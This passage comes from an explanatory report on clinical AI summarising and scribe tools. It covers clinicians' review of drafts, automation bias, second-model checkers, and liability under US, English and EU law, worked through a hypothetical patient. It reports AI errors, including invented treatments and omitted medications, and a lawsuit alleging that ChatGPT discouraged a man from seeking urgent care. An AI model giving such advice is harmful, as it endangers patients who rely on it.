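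Reviewers sometimes catch invented content. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts that found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but doctors writing by hand left out the same items 58% of the time, so most were probably minor.

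*For the record*, a review of AI scribes, cites research in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This success may not transfer to language models, because their errors are usually fluent and medically plausible, while older dictation software often produced words that made no sense in context.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The most direct test of it with a language model is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations.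 For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases, so the loss on those three would be about 28 points if scores on the others were unaffected. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups consulted it.

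The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals which suggests that bad advice does cause harm. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been without any.

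Experience partly protects clinicians from being misled by a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Users might fairly quickly stop trusting a real product with that error rate.

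These experiments are strong evidence that wrong advice influences diagnosis. Evidence on how clinicians review notes is more limited. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a study in which residents (doctors in training) edited AI-drafted discharge summaries less, but the senior doctors who then read them flagged more inaccuracies. This is consistent with automation bias, and it also shows that a second doctor can catch errors the first one missed.

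### Time pressure and loss of skill

*For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, which adds up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. Hospitals buy these tools mainly to save time, so it is tempting to skim the drafts. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (2026) describes a rehabilitation service where the median time to complete a discharge summary fell from 23 minutes to 10, but 9 of the 11 summaries sampled for a safety check had at least one error for the therapist to correct.

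None of these studies varied the time available, so they don't show how many errors haste adds. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, imagine a rushed resident who skims a summary and misses that it lists a discontinued drug as current. The patient keeps taking the drug and is readmitted to hospital. The UC Davis doctors found very similar errors. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, argue that safe use can't depend on individual vigilance alone when clinicians are short of time. They offer no data, but the experiments above support them.

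Doctors who let a model do the summarising for years may gradually get worse at noticing when a summary is wrong. The best-known evidence for this kind of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that after four Polish centres introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. A similar loss of skill in writing and checking notes is plausible, but the case for it so far rests mainly on analogy and invented examples.

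### When the model does better than the doctor

Doctors can also trust a model too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 randomised trial, 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group.

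Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. It suggests that one cause is algorithm aversion, a tendency to override a computer's advice even after learning that the computer is more accurate.

Other trials are more encouraging. Goh and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that 92 doctors deciding how to manage patients scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that doctors trained in AI may benefit more. But the doctors in Pakistan also had that training, and the planted errors still misled them. Training may help doctors use good advice without making them much better at rejecting bad advice.

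These results weaken the case for human review of diagnoses, because a doctor who overrules a more accurate model will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. They are less relevant to review of notes. A written test case contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a real record has gaps that a doctor can fill by talking to the patient. Dr Brandt heard Calloway explain why she stopped metformin and can check a draft of that visit against memory, but a cardiologist reading a summary two months later has no such memory to check it against.

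*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers fail on different cases. Suppose a model and a doctor are each wrong about 10 patients in 100. If their errors are independent, they would both be wrong about only one patient, on average. If they find the same patients difficult, they could both be wrong about all ten, and the doctor's review would catch none of the model's errors. A hospital can measure the overlap by having doctors and the model judge the same cases separately. When they disagree, someone still has to work out which is right.

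### Source links, independent judgement and audits

Many newer tools, such as Duke's Scout, link each statement in a summary to its source in the record. NYU Langone added such links after its study. A Stanford tool called MedAgentBrief combines links with an automatic check for invented content. TechTarget reports that 11 hospital doctors tried it for ten weeks, with drafts emailed to them each night. Made-up content was rare (2%) and the doctors never reported a wrong citation, according to epocrates.

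The pilot did not measure whether the citation links helped anyone catch an error. The links should make an invented or altered fact quicker to check, but an omitted fact has no link. Much of what MedAgentBrief left out either happened after it wrote the overnight draft or was in laboratory data outside the notes, so reading the latest results would help more than checking citations. Explanations of a model's reasoning are less promising. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

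A hospital could also require doctors to form their own view before they see the model's. Calloway's doctor might write down "chest tightness, stopped metformin, penicillin" and then compare the draft with that list. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people outside medicine, Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced over-reliance on AI, but participants liked them least. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which a related technique, teaching medical students to question their first impressions, failed to reduce diagnostic errors. Neither experiment tested the review of clinical notes, and the extra step would use some of the time the tool was meant to save.

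Sampling audits take little time. At UC Davis, entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds, not counting the time spent reading the draft. An audit doesn't protect the patients whose notes it leaves out, but it can show whether a tool is getting worse. The sample has to be fairly large, because if 1% of notes contain a dangerous error, an audit of 50 notes has about a 60% chance of finding none. Even with 356 notes, the UC Davis figure of 5.3% has a margin of error from about 3% to 8%. Auditors also need to apply the same standard each time, because the standard greatly affects the count, and to compare groups of patients, because a demographic pattern is almost impossible to see in one note at a time.

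### A second model as checker

A second language model can compare every note with its source, which no hospital could afford to pay people to do. Fox and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of notes, each a good note and a copy with one error. In eight ordinary designs, a model judged the note as a whole. It ranked the flawed copy below the good one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance is 50%.

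Listing the facts in the consultation first, and then checking the note for each one, worked better:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole note (best ordinary version) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Facts listed and checked in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Facts listed and checked in a single request | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The comparison somewhat favors the single-request method, because that method gave the model much more room to reason than the ordinary designs did. The choice of model also matters. With a Gemini model, an ordinary design flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and 2% of the complete ones.

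Even the best method missed most omissions. Fox and colleagues audited commercial scribes and found omissions in 15.4% of notes. At that rate, the single-request method would correctly flag about 57 of every 1,000 notes, wrongly flag about 52, and miss 97 with omissions. The method costs about five cents a note, so a hospital might still find it worthwhile. But the cut-offs did not carry over to real scribe notes, so each hospital would have to set its own.

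Bedi and colleagues tested CARE, software that gives clinicians this kind of help. It scores each sentence of the record for importance and for whether the summary covers it, then highlights important sentences that seem to be missing. They set the cut-offs using example documents so that, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions should go unflagged. In a small trial, three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with the software. The share of omissions highlighted by either the clinician or the software rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and reviews took no longer.

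That is the best measured effect of any of these remedies, but the measure is generous because it counted an omission as caught once the software highlighted it, even if the clinician ignored it. The share of omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. An automatic check of the edited summaries found that omissions fell by similar amounts with and without the software. On MIMIC hospital records, CARE had to highlight 62% of the source sentences to meet its target, so a doctor checking them would reread most of the record.

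A doctor with little time probably does best to check the details where errors are most common and most dangerous. In Fox and colleagues' audit, the largest group of errors involved medications and allergies. Both are short lists that a doctor can compare with the record in about a minute. For Calloway, that would catch a missing penicillin reaction, and asking whether she takes her tablets would settle the question about metformin.

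## Who is legally answerable for a decision a model influenced

When a clinician misses a model's error and someone is harmed, a court could hold the clinician, the hospital that chose the software, or the developer that built it liable, depending on the facts. The clinician is the easiest to blame. Few courts have ruled on medical uses of language models, so lawyers mostly have to apply older rules to these errors.

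Suppose that in 2026 Ruth Calloway's cardiologist finds an irregular heartbeat and prescribes apixaban, a blood thinner. Later that year a kidney specialist, Dr Osman, plans a biopsy to see how far diabetes has damaged her kidney. Patients normally stop taking apixaban a few days before this procedure because of the risk of bleeding. The hospital's language model summarises her record and leaves the drug out, although it is on her medication list. Osman reads the summary, doesn't open the list or ask her what she takes, and does the biopsy. Calloway bleeds heavily and surgeons have to remove the kidney.

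### Blame, compensation and an explanation

Moral responsibility depends on who could and should have prevented the harm. Osman could have checked the list in seconds. A manager who knew that the summaries sometimes left out drugs, and said nothing, may be just as much to blame, even if the case never reaches court.

Legal liability determines who has to compensate Calloway. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, since an employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence.

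The duty to explain is separate from both. In England, health providers have a statutory duty of candour, which requires them to tell a patient about a serious incident, explain what they know and apologise. The apology is not an admission of liability. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, also expects them to tell patients about unanticipated outcomes. Calloway may want this explanation more than money, but the hospital can't explain fully unless it knows what the software did.

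Yang and Xu warn of "responsibility gaps", where nobody has settled how clinicians, institutions and designers should share accountability. They argue that better accuracy would not close these gaps. The Hastings Center also says it is unclear whether the provider, the health system or the vendor is responsible for errors in AI-written notes. The uncertainty is mostly about the health system and the vendor, because clinicians remain legally accountable for their patients' care.

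### The doctor and the standard of care

To win a negligence claim against Osman, Calloway has to prove that he owed her a duty of care, that he fell below the required standard, that this caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss. The duty and the loss are easy to prove here.

The standard is what a reasonably competent specialist would have done. American courts rely on expert witnesses to establish it. English courts consider whether a responsible body of doctors would support what Osman did, and whether that view is logically defensible. Calloway's experts would probably testify that any competent specialist checks for blood thinners before a biopsy, whatever a summary contains.

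Osman could reply that the hospital told staff to use the summaries, and that Stanford clinicians who searched summaries for omissions found only about half of them. This defence is weak when the medication list was one click away. It would be stronger if the drug appeared only in a scanned letter from another clinic. The standard of care can also change if most specialists come to rely on these summaries. Relying on one may then become reasonable, and a doctor who refuses to use a good tool may eventually fall short of the standard.

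Hindsight works against the doctor. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out. A jury that knows about the apixaban will find it hard to imagine reading the summary without that knowledge.

Calloway's claim could still fail on causation, because biopsies sometimes cause serious bleeding in patients who take no blood thinner. She has to show that the negligence more likely than not caused her injury. If R is the risk of bleeding with the drug divided by the risk without it, the probability that the drug caused a particular bleed is roughly:

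(R − 1) ÷ R

If serious bleeding follows 1% of biopsies without the drug and 3% with it, R is 3, the probability is 67%, and she wins on this point. If the risk with the drug were 1.5%, the probability would be 33%. She would lose on those figures alone, although Osman was just as careless. Evidence about her own case, such as a blood test showing a high level of the drug, could change the answer.

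### Blamed for following the model and for ignoring it

Now suppose the summary does mention apixaban. If Osman thinks the entry is out of date and goes ahead with the biopsy, and Calloway bleeds, the warning he ignored becomes evidence against him. If he postpones the biopsy because of a warning that turns out to be wrong, and a treatable disease gets worse, Calloway could complain that he trusted the software without asking her.

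Several experiments have tested how ordinary people judge doctors' decisions to accept or reject AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, doctors who rejected the advice and provided standard care received no similar leniency.

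Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues used simulated lawsuits to test how jurors judge missed diagnoses. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes two of these lawsuits, in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a CT scan. When an AI system had flagged the problem, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. When the AI had missed it too, the figures were about 50% and 64%, according to the published study in *NEJM AI*. Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor after hearing how often the AI made mistakes, so Osman's lawyers would want the software's false alarm rate in evidence.

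American experiments suggest that doctors take a greater legal risk by rejecting AI advice than by following it, although doctors often assume the opposite (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). Bernstein worries that doctors will respond by ordering scans and tests that patients don't need. His team also found that doctors could reduce their risk by double-checking the AI's results, if they have time.

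These results fit the second version of Calloway's case better than the first. In the first, the model and the doctor missed the same thing, which resembles the condition where jurors were more lenient. But a radiologist and an AI can both miss a faint shadow, whereas apixaban was written in a list. Reading a short scenario also differs greatly from hearing a full trial, and in many European countries judges decide these cases with advice from court-appointed experts.

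### The hospital's own duty

The simplest claim against the hospital is that it employs the doctor and therefore has to pay for the doctor's negligence. In England this usually settles who pays, because an NHS trust is liable for its staff and a state-run scheme covers the cost. Many American doctors are independent contractors rather than employees, but a hospital may still be liable if it presented the doctor as part of its own team.

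Many American states also recognise corporate negligence, which covers the hospital's own failings. A hospital has to provide safe equipment, choose competent staff, and adopt and enforce sensible rules. Calloway would have to prove that the hospital knew, or should have known, that the summaries left out medications, and that a reasonable response would have prevented her injury. Her case would be strong if staff had reported a dozen omissions that spring and the hospital had left the tool unchanged, but probably not if the hospital had tested the tool on its own records and told doctors to check medications separately.

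The plaintiff may struggle to get the evidence. Many states keep hospitals' internal quality reviews confidential so that staff will speak openly, and this could cover an audit showing that managers knew about the omissions. Public hospitals may also have immunity or a cap on damages.

### The developer and product liability

American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its design, a design defect if the design makes every item unsafe, and a warning defect if the maker failed to tell users about a risk. A claimant can prove a manufacturing defect without showing carelessness, but the other two usually depend on what a reasonable developer would have done.

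For a design defect claim, many states require Calloway to describe a safer design that was practical at the time. A good candidate is software that copies current medications from the structured record and leaves the model to write only the rest. An expert could run both versions on past records and count the drugs each one omits.

The harder question is whether software is a product. American courts have traditionally applied product liability rules to physical objects, and the developer would argue that it supplies a service or information. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas its chatbot expressed. A missing drug could arguably be treated as either a defect or an expressed idea.

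The developer can also argue that the doctor is responsible. Under the learned intermediary rule, which began with prescription drugs, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor does not have to warn the patient. If the screen told Osman to verify all medications, that may have been an adequate warning. Courts have long been receptive to this kind of argument. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020), which covers the UK and Ireland, describes them as reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable when a clinician makes the final decision. Bettelheim reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) that, in an Alabama case about a death after heart screening, the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

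Federal law protects the makers of the highest-risk medical devices from many state claims once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the device. A developer whose summarising tool never went through that process probably couldn't use this common defence.

### How contracts shift the loss

Suppose a jury awards Calloway $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the hospital and Osman and 40% to the developer. Without a contract, the developer's share is $400,000. If the hospital agreed to indemnify the developer, meaning to cover its losses from claims, the hospital pays the whole $1 million.

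A liability cap can have a similar effect. Some states let a patient collect the full award from one defendant, who then has to recover the others' shares. If the hospital pays Calloway the full award and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, or $80,000, the hospital loses the other $320,000.

These terms normally don't stop patients from suing, because patients never agreed to them, although the Alabama case shows that a licence can influence how a court sees the developer's role. The terms do weaken the developer's financial incentive to fix the product. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a liability framework from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

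### American rules on clinical software

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the FDA's authority over medical devices. To qualify, the software must support a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely mainly on them. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It now generally does not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

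A tool that summarises a record for a doctor and links to its sources probably falls outside FDA review. Many other tools do too, including some used for clinical decisions, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026). The exemption is based on the assumption that the doctor checks the software's reasoning, so if Osman doesn't, the developer can cite that assumption against him. The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but that would not cover software that isn't legally a device.

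Federal transparency rules partly fill this gap. Since January 2025, developers of certified record systems have had to give users information about the predictive models they supply, including the training data, how well the model performs and how they tested it for fairness. The rules don't cover every tool a hospital buys separately, and it is unclear whether a summary written by a language model counts as a prediction. In December 2025 HHS proposed removing these requirements, so a hospital should check whether they still apply.

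Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, an HHS rule under it has required providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use details such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, the AMA objects that the rule creates new liability for doctors who rely on such tools, although it accepts that the final version is more permissive than the proposal.

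The duty would matter in Calloway's case only if the model's errors differed by a trait such as race, for example if it left out medications more often for Black patients. The duty is also easier to apply to a risk score that uses race as an input than to a language model that processes whatever the notes contain. Even with evidence of such a difference, Calloway would have trouble suing, because American courts have mostly limited private claims under laws like this to intentional discrimination. HHS, however, can investigate unequal effects itself.

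State laws mostly deal with disclosure. Paubox's *Sutter and Memorial Care face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits* lists California's AB 3030, which since January 2025 has required a notice on AI-generated messages to patients about clinical matters, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. It wouldn't cover a summary that only Osman saw. Texas goes further and generally requires providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care. Being told might have prompted Calloway to mention her tablets, but neither law entitles her to compensation for the bleed.

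A less noticed California law, AB 316, may matter more. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Osman, the hospital and the developer could still dispute causation and each other's share of the fault.

### The EU's AI Act and Product Liability Directive

The EU separates safety duties from compensation. Tonekaboni and colleagues explain that the AI Act treats clinical AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment, or a safety component of such a device. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs that assessment. A tool that only condenses existing notes might not count as a device at all, so its developer has an incentive to describe it that way.

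Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. Hospitals will have to follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but not when the system is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

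None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027, but the European Commission proposed postponing it in November 2025. The European Parliament and the member states both backed August 2028 in their 2026 negotiating positions. For some other high-risk uses, including emergency triage, the same package moves the date from August 2026 to December 2027. A separate Commission proposal would exempt medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements.

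The new Product Liability Directive will help patients sooner. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Calloway would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the developer was careless. The developer remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates, and no contract can take away her rights against it.

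The directive also eases her burden of proof. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and her account is likely to be true.

The developer might still defeat the claim by arguing that the summary was merely information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. That argument seems weak if her complaint is about how the software selects what to include. The old rules still apply to older products, so there could be disputes about when a frequently updated model entered the market. The directive also doesn't make Osman or the hospital liable without fault. The Commission had planned a second directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier, but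 withdrew it in 2025.

### How claims have fared so far

The closest real case to Calloway's concerned a company's accuracy claims, not an injured patient. At least four Texas hospitals used software from Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, to summarise patients' conditions. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals, and the two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises and to tell customers about known risks.

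The attorney general relied on consumer protection law, which avoids most of the obstacles a patient faces. A state can challenge a false accuracy claim without showing that anyone was harmed. But such a settlement compensates nobody and sets no rule for how accurate a summary has to be.

More recent lawsuits are about other problems. Several, including *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) against two Californian health systems, concern recording without consent. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a blood clot in his lungs (The News International, *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims*, 2026). The suit also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida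 man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). OpenAI can't argue that there was a doctor between the chatbot and the patient, which would be the best defence for the developer of Osman's software.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. This may be true of AI in general, but there is little sign of it yet for hospital software. The lack of malpractice rulings is not very reassuring, because lawsuits over a new technology take years to appear. Berlin's study of Cook County, Illinois, found that the first suit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first over CT after eight years, and the first over MRI after four.

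### Why logs and recordings matter

The evidence about what happened before the biopsy could point to different people:

| What the evidence shows | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|
| The software read the medication list, but the summary left out apixaban | The developer, and Osman for not checking |
| The software never received the list because of a faulty connection | The hospital, or whoever set up the connection |
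| The summary included apixaban | Osman |
| Nobody had entered apixaban in the record | The cardiologist's clinic |

Record systems usually log who opened which page and when. Such a log could show that Osman opened the summary at 8:02 and never opened the medication list, but it may not include the text of the summary. Running the model again won't reliably reproduce that text, because the output is partly random and the developer may have updated the model since. To trace the fault, the hospital needs to have saved the records the software retrieved, the model version, the prompt, the output and any edits. Yang and Xu recommend audit trails that cover both the model's output and clinicians' changes.

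Patients often have two or three years to bring a malpractice claim, so a hospital that deletes logs after six months, the minimum the AI Act requires, could lose the evidence before Calloway finds a lawyer.

Suppose instead that Osman insists he asked Calloway about blood thinners and she said she took none. If an AI scribe recorded the appointment, the audio would show whether he is right. But in 2026 a judge in Clark County, Washington, ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that a patient had no right to such a recording. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* reports that the patient, Gail Renee Raphael, wanted the recording of a telehealth visit in March, her last with her primary care doctor.

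The AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* explains that the judge considered the audio administrative, much like a doctor's handwritten notes, and therefore outside the patient's right to her medical records. It calls the decision one of the first of its kind in the country. Doctors' groups had also argued that these aids should be shielded from discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence.

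The comparison with handwritten notes seems weak, because notes record what the doctor chose to write down and a recording includes what the patient said. The practical case for the ruling is better, since clinics would otherwise have to store and release many hours of sensitive audio. A county court's decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. A right to request records is also different from discovery, so a court could still order a clinic to hand over a recording in a malpractice case, unless the clinic has already deleted it.

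Doctors have reason to be wary of complete records. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) notes that some institutions permanently store AI findings alongside the images. Given the mock-jury results, a stored warning that a doctor rejected for good reasons could count against the doctor years later, though a short note of those reasons, written at the time, would help. Logs can also protect doctors. Without one, Osman could not prove that the summary left out the drug.

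### Proposals for changing who pays

In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. Vaidya (2026) explains in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the group thinks doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against harm from AI when they have little control over its development and deployment.

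This is fair when a doctor has no practical way to check the output. It is less convincing for Osman, who had the medication list in front of him. The AMA also has an interest in protecting its members. Radiologists disagree about who should answer for AI. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

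Calloway's position would differ a good deal under the main alternatives:

| Proposal | What she would have to show | Main argument for | Main argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer liability | A defect in the software caused the bleed | The developer is best placed to fix the model for every hospital | Doctors and hospitals may check less, and developers may raise prices or withdraw |
| Shared enterprise liability, where the doctor, hospital and developer answer as a group | Someone in the group was at fault, or the system failed | She needn't work out whose mistake it was | Careful members pay for careless ones |
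| No-fault compensation | Her treatment caused the injury | Faster and cheaper than a lawsuit | Less financial pressure to prevent errors, and a fund that someone has to finance |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Nothing, because it pays no compensation | Regulators can spot a fault that looks like a one-off at each hospital | Extra work, and staff may hide errors if lawyers can use the reports |

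New Zealand's no-fault compensation scheme for injuries, in place since 1974, covers harm from medical treatment. Patients don't need to prove negligence, but they still have to show that the treatment caused the injury and that the injury wasn't an ordinary consequence of it, so a bleed after a biopsy could still lead to an argument about causation. Countries without such a scheme would probably struggle to create one only for AI, because patients harmed by an unaided doctor's mistake would reasonably object to being treated worse.

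Shared enterprise liability suits cases where logs are missing or unclear. The hospital and developer could divide the cost by contract, as they do now, but Calloway would be paid first. However, one large award might bankrupt a small developer, so the scheme would need compulsory insurance.

Incident reporting has the strongest case in the short term because it doesn't depend on settling who should pay. Device makers already have to report serious injuries to the FDA, but developers of summarising tools outside the device rules have no equivalent duty. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk. A narrow rule could meet that objection by covering only errors that reached a patient and caused serious harm, or could easily have done so. If ten hospitals each reported a summary that omitted a blood thinner, the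 developer could fix the fault before it harmed more patients.
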